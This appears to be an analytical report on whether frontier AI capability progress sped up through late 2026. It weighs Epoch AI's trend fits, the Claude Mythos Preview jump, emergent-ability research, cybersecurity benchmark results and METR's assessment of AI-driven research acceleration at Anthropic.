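### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two measures it built by applying item response theory to individual questions or attempts. One of these two combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the other used WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

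The curves ranged from steady progress to progress that becomes infinitely fast at a fixed date:

| Curve | What it means for the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning and other models follow separate straight lines, which allows both a jump and a change of pace |
| Line with an optional bend | The pace changes once if the data justify it, without a jump |
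| Logarithmic acceleration | The pace keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | The pace rises in proportion to a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | The pace becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, because a flexible curve can follow past results closely and still forecast badly. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors over later periods. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their six-month errors, since a longer period would have left too little data for testing.

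Developers have also been releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress on a chart of record-setting models. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set records, one used the main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two gave every day equal weight. All four led to the same main conclusions.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, three of the four measures, showed strong evidence of acceleration rather than a single straight-line trend. Fitting reasoning models separately from other models gave the best fit across these three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

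The split works well because the pace depended on the type of model as well as the date. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that scored 137.6 on the ECI. The company's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. If the curve depends only on the date, a result like GPT-4.5's has to be treated as noise, whereas the split puts it on the slower of two lines.

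Epoch AI updated the split for the ECI in September 2026 and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the other line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A single line without a jump would have to bend around then, which helps explain why the earlier study found a bend months before the first reasoning model.

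The split benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend when it drew up its list of curves. A forecaster in mid-2024 did not know this. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened within a few months of one another. Developers let models use more computing power to answer each question, and they relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success. The study can't separate their effects. There is also no longer a slower group for comparison, because Epoch AI counts every model since GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

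Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the reasoning split on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. Forecasts of near-universal ability within months usually assume that the pace of improvement keeps increasing, as it does under an exponential or hyperbolic curve, whereas the reasoning split has it increasing once and then staying constant. The data up to April 2026 were compatible with a single increase, but they were too few to rule out that the pace was still increasing.

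### Why the result may not extend to other work

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line, which assumes no acceleration, predicted best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. Progress on the benchmark may not have sped up, because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. Or the test may have missed an acceleration, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

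If the first explanation is right, not even all programming tasks saw the acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically.

The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems. Rapid improvement on those benchmarks raises both indices, so they are not independent evidence of faster general progress.

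The same kind of test on benchmarks for judgment, management or learning on the job would be more informative about the ability to do nearly all tasks. But few benchmarks outside mathematics and programming cover enough generations of models for such a test.

### Has the public frontier accelerated again?

The frontier first accelerated in 2024, then rose almost linearly until the summer of 2026. A second acceleration would show up as a sustained pace well above 14 points a year.

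Measuring the recent pace requires some care because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, which changes the scores of existing models. Gemini 3 Pro, the best public model in November 2025, scored 153.99 in that winter's fit and 153.06 in the September 2026 fit. The scores of newer models have changed more, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November.

Between those dates, Epoch AI changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and the probability that one model is better than another. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. New benchmark results may account for the rest of Astra's rise. Whatever the cause,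 comparing scores from different fits can give an error of 2 or 3 points, or around two months of progress.

The frontier's pace since Gemini 3 Pro, starting from 153.06 on 18 November 2025, depends heavily on where the calculation ends. These figures include only public models:

| End date | Best public model | ECI score | Average pace since Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 17 points a year |
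| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12 points a year |
| 23 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 167 | 15 points a year |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 21 points a year |

The first two rows have the same score and differ only because no model set a new record over the summer. Progress looks faster when the calculation ends on the day of a record release than when it ends just before the next record. The last two rows also mix scores from different fits. Using the older score of 153.99 for Gemini 3 Pro would lower the October figure to 14 and the November figure to between 20 and 21.

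Until late October, the frontier was almost exactly on its earlier trend, with no sign of a second acceleration. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, just ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to reasoning models up to June, gave 167.2 for that week.

But Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, when the same line gave 167.9, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9. That put it about 6 points above the trend, or five months ahead at 14 points a year. The refitting may explain some of the gap. If it raised Fable 5.2's score by the roughly 2 points that GPT-6 Astra gained after October, the model was about 4 points above the trend, or three and a half months ahead.

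If the old trend still holds, a model has about a 5% chance of scoring at or above the upper edge of a 90% interval. But at least three models had set new records since the trend was fitted: Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. If their deviations from the trend were independent, the chance that at least one would score that far above it was about 14%. Bogaart and colleagues call the rise notable but point out that Fable 5.2 is a single data point.

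GPT-6.2 Astra has since given the result some support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists these two models as the top scorers on the ECI. Because they come from different developers, the record is less likely to be due to a quirk in one company's results.

The recent gap is about as large as the jump in 2024, when reasoning models started 4.7 points above the line for other models. A lasting acceleration followed that jump, and the same could happen now. The frontier could also return to its old pace from a higher level, or the next few models could fall back towards the trend line.

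There are stronger hints of acceleration when developers are examined one at a time. In Epoch AI's September table, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then by 23 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the periods are split at Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 instead, the rates are 14 and 22 points a year. Both results are broadly consistent with METR's estimate, based on evidence from inside Anthropic, that progress there sped up 1.9-fold.

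Progress in OpenAI's best public models sped up less over a similar period. Their scores rose about 13 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, then 18 points a year to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

Part of Anthropic's faster climb was catching up with competitors. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro at release, while Claude Fable 5 took the lead. A company that starts behind can gain more points than the frontier does over the same period. The Fable models are also a separate line from the Opus models, so the comparison may partly reflect a change in the kind of model Anthropic sells.

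As of early December 2026, the public record shows a possible jump of three to five months but does not establish a second acceleration. All of the excess over the old trend appeared in the last few weeks of the record.

A few more months of data may not be enough to show whether progress has accelerated. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 3.5 points in a quarter, and at twice that pace it gains 7. The 3.5-point difference is about half the width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which ran from 159.3 to 165.8. After a full year the difference would be 14 points, more than twice that width.

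## Jumps at single model releases

A change in the pace of progress takes many months to confirm, but a large enough jump would be visible as soon as one model came out. The research group AI Impacts provided a way to measure the size of such a jump in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for sudden leaps in the history of technology to judge how likely one is in AI.

### Sizing a jump in years of earlier progress

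The method compares a new record with the previous one and with the pace before it:

size of jump = (gain over the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose records had been rising by 2 units a year, and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 units is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If a new record only matches the progress expected since the last one, the jump is zero, however long the gap.

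AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, including bridge spans, ship sizes and explosives. It found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of the trends, and at least 100 years in 15. Many of these came from records so sparse or noisy that the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke with an established trend. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

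Even these figures overstate how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts picked technologies that looked likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that about 4 of 50 technologies would show a jump this large and clear. Neither of the two AI cases that AI Impacts investigated had a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the neural network that sharply cut errors in image recognition in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

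AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points for the calculation, and a researcher has to judge whether they form a clear trend. After one jump, AI Impacts still forecasts from the old trend. It assumes a new, faster pace only after two jumps in a row.

The size of a jump can depend more on the assumed shape of the trend than on the data. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Likewise, people who expect AI progress to be hyperbolic will see smaller jumps in the same scores than people who expect it to be exponential.

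The ten-year threshold is far too high for AI, where trends are steep and cover short periods. On an index that rises 15 points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 150 points, more than seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Jumps at AI releases are better measured in months of progress.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most discussed candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic measured both on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161.

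A gain of 8 points would have taken about six months at the earlier pace. It took two, so by AI Impacts' formula the jump was about four months. Anthropic's system card (its published test report) for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising 13.6 points a year, which makes the jump about five months.

To test whether its pace had changed, Anthropic compared the slopes for its earlier and later record-setting models. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the model chosen as the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two ends of that range:

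| Breakpoint | Pace before (points a year) | Pace after (points a year) | Ratio | Record-setting models after the breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | Mythos Preview |

The two rows have almost the same earlier pace but differ in the later pace. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, a single newer model determines the later pace. Because the two models are only two months apart, an error of 2 points in the newer model's score would change that pace by 12 points a year.

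The phrase "over eight months" comes from multiplying two months by 4.28. A pace of 67.4 points a year would add 11 points in two months, but the chart shows a gain of 8. The author suspects a misreading of the chart. The discrepancy may also arise because the two fitted lines meet at the breakpoint but need not pass through Opus 4.6's score. If Opus 4.6 was above the earlier line, the second line has to rise by more than the difference between the two models.

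Mythos Preview's score is uncertain too. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the best version of the model scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. That interval is as wide as five months of progress at the old pace, and about the size of the jump. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, but Anthropic worried most about which ones to include, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

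The choice of date adds to the uncertainty, because companies can announce a model before it is ready for release or hold it back for months. Dating Mythos Preview a month after its announcement would shrink the jump from about four months to three.

Results on single tests were mixed. In one, models had to speed up a piece of low-level code. With the standard scaffold (the software around the model), Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times as fast and Mythos Preview made it 399 times as fast. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times, so changing the scaffold helped more than changing the model. In another test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic later reran this test on identical hardware, Opus 4.6 nearly doubled the result of Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview nearly doubled that of Opus 4.6. The second gain came after only a slightly shorter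 interval than the first.

### The models that followed

After Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend. If Mythos Preview had started a much faster pace, later models should have moved further and further from that trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it was only 1 point above the trend. On the public index, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives it a score of 157, one point more than Opus 4.6.

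These two models are weak evidence against a faster pace. Mythos Preview belonged to a new and more expensive class of models, and Opus 4.7 came out too soon afterwards to have benefited much from it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test:

| Model | Month in 2026 | AECI score when published (95% interval) | Position relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
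| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above, the first Opus model to be so |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Above, by about as much as other recent Mythos models |

In the June fit, Mythos 5 was 2.4 points ahead of Mythos Preview after two months, a pace of about 14 points a year. Anthropic concluded that its models were following the old trend again, "simply shifted up" by the jump, and that this was inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

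That evidence counts heavily against the fastest estimate of acceleration but cannot rule out a doubled pace. At the old pace, Mythos 5 should have gained about 2.7 points. At 1.86 times that pace, it would have gained 5 points, and at 4.28 times, nearly 12. The top of Mythos 5's interval is 6.5 points above Mythos Preview's score.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 fit the same pattern. Anthropic saw no further change of slope in Opus 5's score but called the picture inconclusive. In September it refitted the index, which lowered Mythos 5 to 159.5 and Opus 5 to 160.7. On the refitted index, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, a gain of 2.5 points over Mythos 5 in about three months, again no faster than the old pace.

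Under AI Impacts' rule, a single jump does not justify adopting a steeper trend. The AECI record up to September is best described as a jump of around four or five months followed by progress at the earlier rate.

### Why Anthropic's index jumped

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called their accounts its most direct evidence but also the least publishable, because the details would reveal its research. Outside reviewers received more information.

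Anthropic also found that several early claims of AI contributions were overstated. In some apparent discoveries, Mythos Preview had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The jump could not show what Mythos Preview would do for AI research, because only older models were available while Anthropic was building it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considered four explanations. First, the score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with competitors. Second, the company could have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. Third, AI could have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, so progress on those tasks would keep speeding up. Fourth, AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible.

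If an unusually large increase in training compute caused the jump, it should happen only once, because a company can't keep making increases that large. If AI research is feeding back into better models, the gap should widen with each release. The results from June to September fit a single jump better.

The evidence on compute is indirect. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times as large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an outside guess that training took about 10²⁷ calculations, which would fit the industry's long-run trend. The run could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

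The catch-up explanation is hard to test because nobody had measured Mythos Preview on the public index when Todd wrote. He reported an outside estimate that it was on trend, but a reader pointed out that the estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so it was not independent evidence. Todd's best guess was that the AECI includes more programming and long computer tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the public index. If so, Mythos Preview could have jumped on the AECI but not on the public index. He expected an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours if the jump carried over to METR's tasks, but METR later measured 3.1 hours.

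### GPT-4's long lead

Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the public ECI for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

How long a model's lead lasts depends on the size of its jump and how fast competitors improve. Before April 2024 the frontier was rising by about 8 points a year. If competitors were improving at that rate, GPT-4's one-year lead means it started about 8 points ahead of them. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, the same head start would last seven months, which is still twice as long as o1's lead.

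GPT-4 may therefore have been further ahead of its competitors than any later model. Its jump over the earlier trend is harder to measure, because Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier starts in December 2021 and includes few record-setting models from before GPT-4. Those models give only a rough idea of the pace at that time. A long lead may also reflect delays at other companies, so it isn't a reliable measure of how fast OpenAI had improved.

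### How a metric can create or hide a jump

A smooth improvement in ability can produce a jump in test results if the test counts only complete success. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability, and one uncorrected error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is the per-step reliability multiplied by itself 50 times:

| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
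|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors, but success on the 50-step task stays below 1%. Raising it from 90% to 98% increases success on the task about 70-fold. Scores on this test would therefore barely reflect the first improvement and would exaggerate the second. Real AI agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so their results will be less extreme than in this simple model.

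Historical jumps have arisen in the same way. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none counted towards the Atlantic speed record until one could fly the distance, so more than a decade of gradual gains in speed appeared in the record at once.

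Whether something is a jump can also depend on the exact task. For sending a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, brought about 2,000 years' worth of progress in speed at once. But it was so slow that, by Grace's calculation, a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

A jump created by a threshold can have real consequences, even though it is not evidence that the underlying ability has started to grow faster. For example, a company that needs a 50-step task done gets almost no value from a system that succeeds once in 200 attempts, but a great deal from one that succeeds once in three.

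### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then far better. If this pattern was typical, nobody could predict the next larger model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller ones. But Wei and colleagues also warned that all-or-nothing scoring might conceal gradual progress.

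Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities usually seem to emerge suddenly because of how they are scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of these apparent cases occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When the researchers scored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, accuracy improved smoothly with size. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

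Later work found that scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, even on measures that give partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, this made it possible to predict when the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

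Neither side of the dispute denied that success on a particular task can rise abruptly. Later results suggest that partial scores and extra training can often, but not always, give warning of such rises.

### Abrupt gains in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has produced the sharpest recent changes. ExploitBench, a security benchmark with 41 targets, awards up to 16 points for progress on each one and also counts complete successes. Anthropic's results for four of its models show how differently the two measures can behave:

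| Model | Average points out of 16 | Complete successes in about 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average score rose 1.8-fold and complete successes rose about 50-fold. A threshold explains much of the rise in complete successes, but not all of the change, because the average score, which includes partial credit, also rose far more than it had between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and thought its skill at them probably came from general improvement.

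The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had beaten its hardest network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, never beat that network.

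The models ran with their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The change from never succeeding to always succeeding was also measured on the whole network, so a smaller improvement on each part of the task could have produced it. Still, a task that had been out of reach became routine within a few months, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

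Signs of an effect also appear outside tests. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to selected partners to find and fix flaws. Part of the rise may reflect how hard the partners searched, so the number doesn't directly measure the model's ability.

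### A general jump or a jump in some domains?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Its jump on the AECI, which may itself lean towards programming, was smaller, at four or five months. The evidence for a jump in cybersecurity is fairly strong because it comes from separate tests by several organizations.

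The evidence for a jump in general ability is weaker. Claude Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5, took first place on the public ECI in June, but the frontier was still on its earlier trend in late October. The Mythos generation was therefore a larger advance over Anthropic's earlier models than over the industry's frontier. The first reasoning models are stronger evidence of a jump, since they were about nine months ahead of the trend for other models. However, that jump was across a whole class of models, and it was measured on an index that consists largely of mathematics and programming.

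No single release so far has clearly raised ability across most kinds of cognitive work at once. Jumps the size of Mythos Preview's would have to come one after another to bring near-universal ability within months. A gain of 8 points every two months would triple Anthropic's earlier pace, but the company's index shows only one gain of that size from April to September.

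## Evidence from inside one developer

Anthropic's released models fit a jump in April 2026 followed by progress at roughly the old pace, but outsiders cannot see the company's newest models. Between August and October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out whether progress there had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though much of the evidence remains secret.

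### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The investigation took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw forecasts for a future model, along with metrics from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

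METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its conclusions about the newest models therefore depend on scores that Anthropic supplied.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

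### How much faster

METR compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The ratio of the two is a progress multiplier: at a multiplier of 2, a developer makes two years of earlier progress in one year. METR estimated the multiplier in several ways, mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Estimate | Progress multiplier | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
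|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | About 24 (16 to 36) |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | 23 (18–34) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| AECI with all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |

The overall judgment draws on more than benchmarks, and not everyone on the team shared it.

The 95% interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumption about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This range is therefore a better guide than the interval to what the index can establish, and its lower end would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

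When METR included other developers' models, the multiplier fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The narrower analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make recent gains look larger and put the true multiplier closer to 1.4. Or competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then exaggerate their ability and distort the comparison, and 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. The published data do not show which explanation is correct.

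Similarly, if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. METR also warned that models had nearly saturated many of the benchmarks.

Even so, the result was higher than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising, from 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, to about 1.7 times in a system card for a Haiku model.

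### Unreleased models and the one-off jump

The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added the latest unreleased models. These models are also evidence about whether Anthropic's pace had changed permanently. Mowshowitz thinks it is defensible to read the public models as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR dated an unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could start using it. A chart using this date includes progress that a chart of public releases would miss. It also shows when a model could first have helped with research on its successors.

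However, some of the unreleased models add little independent evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at METR's fitted pace of 29 points a year. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, much of the case for a lasting change depends on the other unreleased models, especially a high-scoring one that METR calls Model 4.

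dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well. Some rough arithmetic shows why the data cannot easily separate this from METR's account. A multiplier of 1.9 and a recent pace of 29 points a year imply an earlier pace of about 15. Suppose the jump was worth 5 points:

| Account of the past year | Points gained over the year | Expected pace afterwards |
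|---|---|---|
| A jump, then the old pace | 20 | 15 points a year |
| A jump and a pace 1.63 times as fast | About 30 | About 25 points a year |
| A pace 1.9 times as fast, with no jump | 29 | 29 points a year |

The last two accounts give almost the same total and similar forecasts, so the choice between them matters less than whether there was any lasting acceleration. A jump alone would leave Anthropic about 9 points short of METR's trend after a year, more than the uncertainty in a typical score.

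METR itself had seen little sign of acceleration five months earlier, in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model a "roughly on-trend capability advancement" (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

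The two judgments need not conflict. The June test was too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, and Anthropic had shared little additional evidence. By November, METR had seen newer models and far more internal data. Still, METR's change of view depends heavily on evidence the public cannot inspect.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic was still increasing its compute, but the increase had not sped up enough to explain the extra progress. Todd had considered an unusually large increase in training compute one of the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview, and this finding weakens that explanation.

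METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. The percentage applies only to the extra progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI the pace would still be 1.2 times what it was before. If the pace is only 1.3 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.24 of the added 0.3.

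The explanation also changes over time. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is about why progress was still fast a year later.

In interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

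So far AI mostly helps human researchers instead of replacing them. METR did not think AI could yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

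Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Forecasts of near-universal ability within months usually depend on such further acceleration. But failing to find a bottleneck is weaker evidence than finding that progress has continued to speed up. The AECI also consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR did not know how far the same acceleration extended to messier work, which near-universal ability would include.

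### What readers cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

METR published a table of the information it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can redraw the AECI chart and test other trend lines, as dprkay did, but they cannot check the case for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI or judge how thoroughly METR looked for bottlenecks.

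Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic allowed METR to publish only part of its argument, and that the full case is stronger. That is possible, since most of the team settled on a multiplier of about 2 after seeing the hidden evidence. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore have widened the disagreement.

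METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to move faster. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

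### Staff surveys

Employees' estimates of the speedup are much higher than METR's, but they measure labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work. Labor uplift can be far larger than the progress multiplier because research also needs computing power for experiments and training runs. Cotra describes a tenfold labor uplift as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more valuable than a team ten times as large, because large teams lose time to coordination.

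In spring 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that readers could not tell what question the employees were asked or how long they spent answering it. Redwood Research asked Anthropic for its institutional view of a precisely defined quantity, or to say so if it considered the survey a low-effort exercise.

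By October the figure had risen to about 12. It came from informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

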